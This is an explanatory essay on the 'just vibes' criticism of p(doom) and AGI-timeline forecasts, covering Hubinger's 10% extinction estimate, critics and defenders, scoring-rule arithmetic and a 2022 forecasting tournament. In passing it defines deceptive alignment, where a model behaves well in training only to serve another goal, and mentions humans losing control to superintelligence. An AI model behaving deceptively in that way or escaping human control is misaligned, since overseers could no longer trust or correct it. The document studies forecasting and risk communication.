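# The "just vibes" charge against p(doom) figures and AGI timelines

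## The September 2026 dispute over a 10% chance of human extinction

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned in protest and whose post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

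A figure like Hubinger's is called a p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People in the field also share AGI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will match humans across most cognitive work. Critics call both kinds of forecast "just vibes", meaning feelings with a number attached. Defenders reply that a judgment can be informative even when nobody can write down a calculation behind it.

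In the longer text in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger rates the risk from present models as low. Hubinger's worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which could arise once AI systems start improving themselves and which Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align. GDN Online pointed out that Hubinger did not explain how humans would be wiped out. Hubinger gave readers an outcome, a deadline, a lower bound and a general concern, but no steps leading from that concern to 10% rather than 2% or 40%.

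### What kind of number this is, and how one would grade it

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. An insurer who says that 10% of young drivers will crash this year has a reference class, a set of past cases whose frequency serves as an estimate for the next one. Nobody has a reference class of civilisations that built superintelligence. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* says that someone who gives 20% does not mean that doom has happened 20% of the time in some set of cases.

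Credences can still do well or badly, provided there are enough of them to check. A forecaster has good calibration if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Scoring rules turn a forecaster's record into a grade. The best known is the Brier score, which takes the stated probability *p*, sets the outcome *o* to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the difference:

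(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose one of ten unrelated events happens. A forecaster who said 10% every time scores 0.81 on the event that happened and 0.01 on each of the other nine, for an average of 0.09. A forecaster who said 1% every time averages about 0.098, and one who said 50% averages 0.25. The 10% forecaster does best, but only slightly better than the 1% forecaster, and it would take far more than ten events to tell those two apart with any confidence.

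If humans are still around in September 2036, Hubinger's forecast (read as exactly 10%) will have a Brier score of 0.01, and a sceptic's 0.1% will have a better score of 0.000001. If humans are extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The sceptic will therefore do better in any comparison that gets scored, even if the risk really was 10%. Forecasters can be tested only on other questions, whose outcomes people would survive to see, and it is open to argument whether skill on those carries over to forecasting extinction.

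### Three complaints from outside

Wright (2026) worded the charge most sharply in Gizmodo's *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, arguing that nobody, including researchers at the leading labs, has a formula for the odds of an AI apocalypse, and that presenting hunches as statistics confuses an already anxious public. The wide range of estimates helps Wright's case. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, has said 5% to 50%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over its pace, has said 70%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Shendruk (2026) made much the same point as Wright in a newsletter piece, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" that is backed by the speaker's reputation.

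Wright also suspects a sales pitch, in which companies announce a terrifying number and then present themselves as the only people fit to build the technology. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied to claims of that kind that the staff are simply scared. Which of them is right matters a good deal for trust in the companies, but less for the accuracy of the number, since people with either motive could be right or wrong about the odds.

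In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026), an engineer who previously worked at Bluesky, argued that most people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead assume it is an expert estimate, yet no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinctions. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold grants that credences are useful for comparing and updating beliefs, but advises warning people without giving numbers.

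Gold concludes rather quickly from "there are no data on extinction" that "the number has no evidence behind it". The pace of self-improvement and the lack of an alignment plan are both relevant to the risk, even if neither determines a figure. Leaving the number out also makes the claim ambiguous. Gold's own post says AI poses "serious risks", which one reader could take to mean a chance of one in ten and another one in ten thousand.

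In October, the economist Tim Harford asked what such a forecast is for. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) starts from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made pundits accountable by tying their forecasts to an objective measure and waiting for a deadline. That method can't confirm a prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Harford does mention AIRO, a newer project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller AI disasters that people would survive. Harford observes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Some do want to help with a decision, but even then accuracy may not be enough, so this objection would apply even if Hubinger's 10% were exactly right. Harford gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions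 per second. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the planners hadn't asked what the company needed to know, which was whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles.

### "It only reports my uncertainty"

People who use p(doom) have a standard answer to Wright and Gold, which is that a probability only describes the speaker's own state of mind and nobody ever claimed to have calculated it. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended probabilities of this kind at length. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, largely agrees with Wright about where the numbers come from. He puts the risk at 10% to 20%, and has also told CNN, in a remark quoted by Axios, that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

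There is a decent argument that gut feeling need not disqualify a number. The blog post *how do we make uncertainty usable* notes that a particular company cannot go bankrupt repeatedly to supply a frequency, yet investors price the risk rather than dismiss it as speculation. The analogy is limited, because thousands of other companies have gone bankrupt and investors who misjudge the risk lose money, so their guesses get corrected. Still, it shows that serious decisions often involve one-off events and informal judgment.

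In November, Dean Valentine, writing on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI-risk discussion takes place, accepted the stock answer as a description of what insiders mean but denied that it settles anything. Valentine (2026), *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that when an apparent expert states a probability within their own field, listeners infer that some well-understood procedure produced it. This inference is reasonable because most of the probabilities they encounter, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, did come from one. If a financial adviser told you your portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to having guessed, you would be angry, even if the adviser sincerely believed the figure at the time, because the context led you to change your beliefs more than a guess warrants.

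Valentine suggests four options and does not much like any of them. The speaker can explain the whole situation (no good models exist, researchers disagree on background assumptions, but the speaker would say 20% if forced), which is accurate but rarely quoted in full. Vague words, such as "a small but serious chance", omit the estimate. Survey statistics are factually correct but do not give the speaker's own view. Or the speaker can decline to give a number while insisting that the risk is far too high, which Valentine thinks conveys hardly anything.

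The worry about quotation is fair. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", which marks the estimate as subjective about as clearly as a short post can, but it did little to stop the uproar. Shendruk quoted the post correctly, then a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance of destruction "by 2030", which cuts the time span by more than half. Axios, much like Valentine, describes 10% as a figure that can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while outsiders hear something like Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Valentine offers an analogy and Axios an observation, but neither measured what people inferred from Hubinger's post.

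A single percentage can also fail to communicate a judgement between specialists. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know that only 1/6 of the die's faces have stars, which Lohn calls Belief, and as many as 4/6 could have them, which is Plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance.

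Lohn then writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] and an expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would both report a probability of 25%, since each puts three times as much weight against catastrophe as for it, even though the first claims to know a great deal and the second almost nothing. A Bayesian might answer that the two should accept the same bets today and differ only in how far new evidence would move them. That is true, but a legislator deciding whether to act now or pay for more research would want to know which of the two experts gave the figure.

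### Why the figures do not line up

Wright's list of numbers includes an older one of Hubinger's, a "chance of existential risk from AI" of around 80%. The original exchange does not support the conclusion that Hubinger had become far less worried or was making numbers up, although the contrast with the new ">10%" suggests one or the other.

The exchange took place in the comments under *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a post that Hubinger published as evhub. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training only because this serves another goal. Hubinger had offered several estimates "off the top of my head" and asked readers not to take them too seriously. When a reader asked whether one of them was unconditional, Hubinger confirmed that it was and added, "I usually give ~80% chance of existential risk from AI." Existential risk includes extinction but also covers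 futures in which people survive and permanently lose control. In the same thread, Hubinger assigned about 80% of the total risk to those non-extinction outcomes and gave "~20% on extinction specifically", although a fifth of 80% is 16%. None of these figures had a time limit.

Hubinger's comparable estimates are roughly 16% to 20% for extinction at any time, given in 2022, and more than 10% for extinction within ten years, given in 2026. Someone who thinks most of the danger falls in the next decade could give both estimates without having changed their mind, so the two figures don't show whether Hubinger's view changed.

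Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gave several answers in one comment in that thread. The table lists them alongside Hubinger's and a figure that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Axios in 2025.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2022 | about 80% | existential catastrophe from AI | none given |
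| Hubinger, 2022 | about 20% | extinction | none given |
| Hubinger, 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Christiano, 2022 | about 20% | catastrophe from misaligned AI | this century |
| Christiano, 2022 | about 40% | existential catastrophe from AI, all causes | this century |
| Christiano, 2022 | about half of that 40% | extinction | this century |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none quoted |

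Christiano also said that the misalignment estimate had varied between 5% and 25% over the years. By 2023 people asked the question so often that paulfchristiano (2023) wrote *My views on “doom”* to answer many versions of it in one place, starting with the difference between dying and having a bad future.

Mismatched definitions can create an apparent disagreement or hide a real one. A commenter on King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, gives the example of two people who both think humans will very likely lose control to AI but doubt that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts loss of control as doom and says 90%, while Bob counts only extinction and says 5%. Alice then wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in control, when he expects them to lose it and considers that an acceptable tradeoff.

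### Objections from people who share the fear

Some of the strongest objections to p(doom) come from people who think catastrophe is likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own figure Shendruk lists as above 95%, criticized the practice of trading these numbers in a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces in full. He had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, and they began trading p(doom) instead. He thinks the useful quantity is the chance of doom given some course of action. He argues that people with the same number may have wildly different models of how AI will go, that forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort it, and that most people have never had the calibration training to state one meaningfully. Socially, he says, the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum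 policy they think necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

The point about courses of action is a serious one, and a defence of p(doom) illustrates it. *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts doom at around 80%, with the other 20% coming mostly from the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. The 80% is therefore in large part a forecast of what the US government will do. If that government used the figure to decide whether to intervene, it would be relying partly on a guess about its own behaviour.

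Yudkowsky's replacement question also has problems. Commenters asked whose policy it should be and how low the remaining risk must be before extinction counts as prevented. One said it was "crazy to never give bottom-line estimates" when discussing AI takeover, and another pointed out that giving several numbers together lets people check one another for consistency.

Isaac King makes a more tactical argument, that most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone odd, and reject both when they hear them together. Campaigners got the world to worry about nuclear war and climate change without first persuading people to adopt Bayesianism. King advises telling a general audience in ordinary words that the technology is a gamble. Gold, on the other side of the dispute, recommended something similar.

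In the partial defence, the author agrees that people mean different things by p(doom), would not bother to spread the term, and admits to being uncalibrated, but still finds the number useful for opening a conversation. An answer below 1% from someone at an AI lab suggests to the author that the person has not met the arguments, although the person may have met them and disagreed. If the answer is 80%, the two can skip ahead to what the person should do about it. Either way the next question is "why?", and for that purpose calibration "is not interesting". This seems a good reason to ask a colleague for a number, but a much weaker reason to announce one to the general public.

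### Four charges in one word

"Vibes" covers at least four different accusations, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

One objection is that the number has no meaning. That is a fair complaint about a p(doom) given without an outcome or a date. It doesn't apply to Hubinger's sentence, which gives both and commits Hubinger to treating extinction by 2036 as more likely than drawing the only marked ball from an urn of ten.

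Another claim is that no method produced the number. Wright and Shendruk have good grounds for it, and Hinton, for one, concedes the point. Hubinger had reasons for worry but showed no procedure for turning them into 10%.

A third criticism is that nothing shows the number to be accurate. This does not follow from the lack of a method, though people tend to assume it does. Forecasters can have excellent or terrible records whether they work by feel or through explicit steps in a spreadsheet. Settling the question requires Hubinger's scores on other forecasts, and Wright, Gold and Valentine cite none. The accuracy of the 10% is therefore unsupported, but this does not show that the figure is wrong.

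The last charge is about how the number is used. Critics say it misleads the people who hear it or cannot justify policy. Valentine's adviser and Harford's mainframe company are both examples of this charge, and neither depends on the estimate being bad. Better forecasting would not answer the charge by itself, because the charge depends on what listeners take a percentage to mean and on what a government must be able to show the people its decisions will burden.

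## The 2024 essay against using extinction probabilities in policy

Scott Alexander returned to the dispute over such numbers in spring 2024 with *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues against the view that probabilities only make sense for events that repeat, and so not for a one-off such as the first landing on Mars.

Alexander first argues that words like "unlikely" are less precise than percentages. A space agency's experts might call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", but the same phrase describes reaching Pluto by then, which would take extraordinary luck, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. Adding more grades of "unlikely" to distinguish these would produce a worse version of the percentage scale. "Unlikely" also covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance, for which an agency might well plan differently.

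He also denies that a probability has to tell you how much the speaker knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads. So does a coin that you suspect is biased, if you have no idea which way, and so does some unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labelled "heads" and "tails" at random. You know a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing about the mystery process, but 50% is right for both because it describes the balance between outcomes. If you want to know how much evidence the speaker has, you can ask. (Lohn would rather print the ignorance next to the number.)

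Alexander's third argument is that some people's probability estimates are useful. Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, is well calibrated, and an oil trader who relied on its figures would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of the event. He admits that probabilities about AI are more lightly held than those about impeachments or Mars, but thinks a number is still the best way to state a lightly held opinion. He puts the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20%.

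Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, hosts of the podcast Increments, are critical rationalists. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, they think knowledge grows when people make guesses and criticise them, not when people adjust the probabilities of their beliefs. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, they call it "insane" to let 50% mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". Masrani (2020) explains why in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. The philosopher Toby Ord had started from experts' rough view that AI has a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying, also as an expert, that the chance is 0.00001%. Neither person has given the other a reason to change their estimate. Unless data constrain the number, Masrani says, it measures only how confident the speaker feels, and anyone can defend any number that way.

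This is a good objection to using a number in place of an argument, but people who refuse to give numbers still judge some outcomes more likely than others. In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Masrani would not even say whether the chance of human extinction or collapse within a century was above one in a million. But Masrani put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture, and agreed that humanity's future would have looked less solid on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis. Such judgments are harder to check without numbers.

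### No reference class, no theory, and a duty to explain

In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, published a different kind of criticism. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that extinction forecasts have too little basis to justify what governments might do with them. They say they largely agree with Alexander about unique events, and they don't object to academics making these forecasts or companies using them.

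Narayanan and Kapoor begin with reference classes, which they treat as more useful for some forecasts than others. You can learn nearly everything about a coin from its past tosses. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might shift by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough for insurance. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but forecasters could compare it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. One of their readers suggested encounters between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That comparison is much more alarming than the industrial revolution,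 and a forecaster can't determine from the historical record which of them to use.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have seen thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from size to frequency. They can also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have tried something similar for AI by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that assumption is far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and even if it were correct, it would not show whether people would lose control.

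That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament cited in the essay, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments), though the two groups' medians differed only by a factor of about eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the numbers to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Safety researchers can also show commitment to the cause by giving a high p(doom). These reasons are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those less persuasive, and they justify the omission by saying that the burden of proof lies with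 those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for politics, but we can't use it to judge whether the estimates are too high on balance.

Narayanan and Kapoor end with an argument about legitimacy, based on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because people can ignore them, but a company can't ignore a government ban on releasing an AI model openly (in a form anyone can download and modify). Officials must therefore be able to explain the probability they acted on, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster.

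Even if a forecaster were perfectly calibrated, a minister would have no reason to give the company if the forecaster could not explain the 10%. But the principle is hard to apply, because people who think unrestricted AI may kill them could say that the state is exposing them to danger based on a belief they reasonably reject, namely that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor treat inaction as the default that needs no such justification, and the lack of evidence about AI does not settle whether they are right to do so.

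### Could a track record expose someone who overstates rare risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons not to trust an unexplained extinction estimate just because the forecaster has the best record. First, skill may not carry over from one subject to another. If a brilliant election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, you would not start preparing for aliens. Second, they argue mathematically that a forecaster could overestimate rare events by orders of magnitude and still have a record that looks as good as anyone's.

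Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so answers 1% for a one-in-a-thousand event. By their calculation, F would need roughly a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting a better score than G under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened). Under the Brier score, F would need roughly a trillion.

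The totals are this large because F and G answer different questions in the essay's set-up. Each forecaster's average depends on which questions they happened to get and how those turned out, and this random variation hides F's tiny advantage. Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. If F and G answer the same questions, they tie exactly on 99% of them, and their scores can differ only on those with true probabilities below 1%.

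Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case, but it only takes a few lines. Call G's floor *e* (here 0.01) and take a question whose true probability *p* is below it. If the event happens, F does worse than G, and the difference in their log scores is ln(*p*/*e*), a negative number. If it does not happen, F does better by about *e* − *p*. The first outcome has probability *p*, so F's expected gain is about

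*p* ln(*p*/*e*) + *e* − *p*

The average of this over all values of *p* from 0 to *e* is *e*/4. The variance of the gain is also about *e*/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected total gain over *N* questions is 1.645 standard deviations:

*N* × *e*/4 = 1.645 × √(*N* × *e*/4)

So *N* is about 10.8/*e*. With a floor of 1%, that means about 1,000 questions if they all have true probabilities below 1%. If the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one in a hundred is that rare, so it takes about 100,000. The Brier score does no worse, needing about 80,000 evenly spread questions rather than a trillion. (Only about five of the thousand rare events would actually happen, so the normal approximation is rough, but it gets the order of magnitude right.)

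Bigger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chances are one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but the forecaster's numbers imply only a 5% chance of that. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that such overestimates are "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore wrong as a general claim about scoring.

This does not justify p(doom) figures, however. The calculation assumes a thousand rare events that have already resolved, are independent of one another, and resemble AI extinction closely enough for skill at forecasting them to count as skill at forecasting it. Nobody has such a set of events. A forecaster could answer a thousand questions about coups, volcanic eruptions and bank failures without exaggerating small risks. That record would be useful, but one would still have to argue that the forecaster would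 also avoid exaggerating the risk from superintelligence. The aliens example is a better argument than the F and G example.

### Does scoring reward high answers?

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules encourage forecasters to overestimate rare risks. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset, while overstating a rare risk brings only a small penalty. They conclude that it is rational for a forecaster with only a vague range in mind to answer from its upper end.

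Take someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01% and 10% sure that it is 10%. The median of these beliefs is 0.01%. The mean is a hundred times higher:

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%

Both the log score and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Here that is the mean. If *m* is the mean and the person answers *q*, the expected Brier score is

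*m*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *m*)*q*²

and this is lowest when *q* = *m*. Betting makes the same point. Over a thousand separate risks, each with this same uncertainty, the person would expect about ten to come true. Someone who answered with the median every time would be predicting a tenth of one.

In an endnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the rules ask for the mean, but suggest that what we intuitively call a "true belief" might be closer to the median. This makes sense because the person in the example thinks the risk is very probably negligible, and nobody who heard only the mean, 1%, would guess that. But the median, 0.01%, leaves out a one in ten chance that the risk is as high as 10%, which a government would want to know.

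The mean can also be lower than the median. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 10% and 10% sure that it is 0.01% has a median of 10% and a mean of about 9%. Honest scoring gives weight to unlikely possibilities, which raise the answer when the forecaster mostly expects safety and lower it when the forecaster mostly expects danger.

### Replies, and the authors' own policy

Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that changes in an estimate carry information. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the site gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate was 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same weeks, some commentators wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack and others that it wouldn't, and a reader would have struggled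 to combine these statements. The example supports forecasting, but on the kind of geopolitical question where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that it works. Hickman's more relevant argument is that much of the value for policymakers lies in working out what would come before a catastrophe and which events should change their minds. A government could use that work without trusting any particular estimate of extinction risk.

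Narayanan and Kapoor would keep forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, provided the question is meaningful. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but pointed out that the question defined parity by exam results, which they thought had little bearing on the world outside exams.

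In the Doom Debates episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira discussed Kapoor's defence of the essay and attributed all of it to a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief comes in degrees which people should update on evidence. This criticism mostly misses the essay's argument. Shapira recommended Alexander's post to listeners, which Narayanan and Kapoor had already cited with approval. A Bayesian can accept that everyone is entitled to a credence about AI extinction and still think the available credences are too poorly supported to justify a ban.

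Aryeh Englander made a stronger objection in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". Englander asked how they could be so confident about what would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. Englander agreed with their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted policies that also help if the risk is high. A philosopher asks a related question in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, which is whether people who confidently dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think we should ignore a risk that isn't. Uncertainty about the probability doesn't by itself support either position.

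Narayanan and Kapoor's next major statement, the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), partly answers Englander's criticism. They add that the costs and benefits of AI policies are uncertain too, and that sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. They therefore recommend robust policies, which stay helpful or at least harmless if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Early warning systems, whistleblower protections and research on risks would all qualify. They also soften the claim that Englander questioned, now saying only that nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, "might" make catastrophic risks worse. They accept that it might help to contain a superintelligence.

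But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open model releases and more competition between developers, which they acknowledge are not robust policies and could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Choosing that risk over the risks of the opposite policies requires some view of how likely an uncontrollable superintelligence is. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, partly because a system that took instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. That argument is reasonable, but it is an informal judgment about an unprecedented technology, much like the judgments behind a high p(doom). Their remaining defence rests on the burden of proof.

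They say more about that burden in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. There they set a higher bar for measures that act on harms that have not yet occurred, restrict people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They count export controls on chips as a modest intervention and licences for each new model as a drastic one. Their argument is about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it does not use extinction probabilities. Their main practical point is that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access gives governments only a little time, which they should use to protect hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers. Even someone with a p(doom) of 50% would have to answer that point, because a high risk does not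 make a restriction enforceable.

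## The 2022 forecasting tournament and how its forecasts turned out

The hundredfold spread that Narayanan and Kapoor cited comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. By Williams's count, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part, and about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Participants made forecasts, argued over them in teams and revised them. The institute paid bonuses for accuracy and for written arguments that persuaded others.

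One question was how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. Hadshar and the institute report medians of 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicted what the other participants would say, and the best predictors earned the reward. In both groups, the people who did best at this gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for AI extinction was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, which was less than a tenth of the median for all the AI experts.

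The 0.24% comes from only five people, so it is weak evidence for the sceptics. Superforecasters did better on this measure because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The measure also rewards whoever best predicts a group's answer, even if the whole group is wrong.

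The medians also don't show how widely participants disagreed. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares their answers on several extinction questions. On each, the 95th-percentile answer was thousands of times the 5th-percentile answer, even after excluding people who answered zero, most of whom were superforecasters. The choice of average also matters, because the highest of the usual averages was at least 12 times the lowest.

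### Why debate changed so few minds

The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

If one side's forecasts rest on evidence that the other side lacks, months of sharing evidence should bring the two closer. The tournament's format may be part of the reason they didn't converge. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered waiting more than a week for feedback and working in teams with mostly anonymous members. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

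Different AGI timelines explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure. The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because fewer people answered this survey.

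Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war. These threats work in quite different ways, so something more general must be influencing all three estimates. It could be temperament or a considered view of how well institutions cope with danger. Recruitment may also matter, since 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated extinction risk as a priority.

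### Accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction too

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and in September the institute published the scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

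| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

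On each line, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than either group expected. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the right figure is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65.

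The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, and this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

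Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

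The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result weakens any defence of a p(doom) that relies on the forecaster's track record. That defence works only if accurate forecasters tend to favour some estimates over others, and here they were no more inclined towards high or low risks than inaccurate ones. Superforecasters also did no better than the experts in this tournament, which undermines the popular argument for trusting their low estimate of 0.38% because they have the best records.

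This result doesn't prove that skill never carries over. Participants' scores were close together and there were only 38 questions, some about hydrogen prices, so a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. The people most and least worried about AI had also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so those outcomes had little chance of showing which group was right.

### What rounding a forecast destroys

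The evidence that intuitive numbers carry information is much better for short-run questions. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites a leading textbook on intelligence work before testing the usual defence of vague words. The textbook's author, Mark Lowenthal, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and answers that the analyst is "back to relying on gut feeling". Lowenthal made this complaint in 2006, and Wright made much the same one about p(doom) twenty years later.

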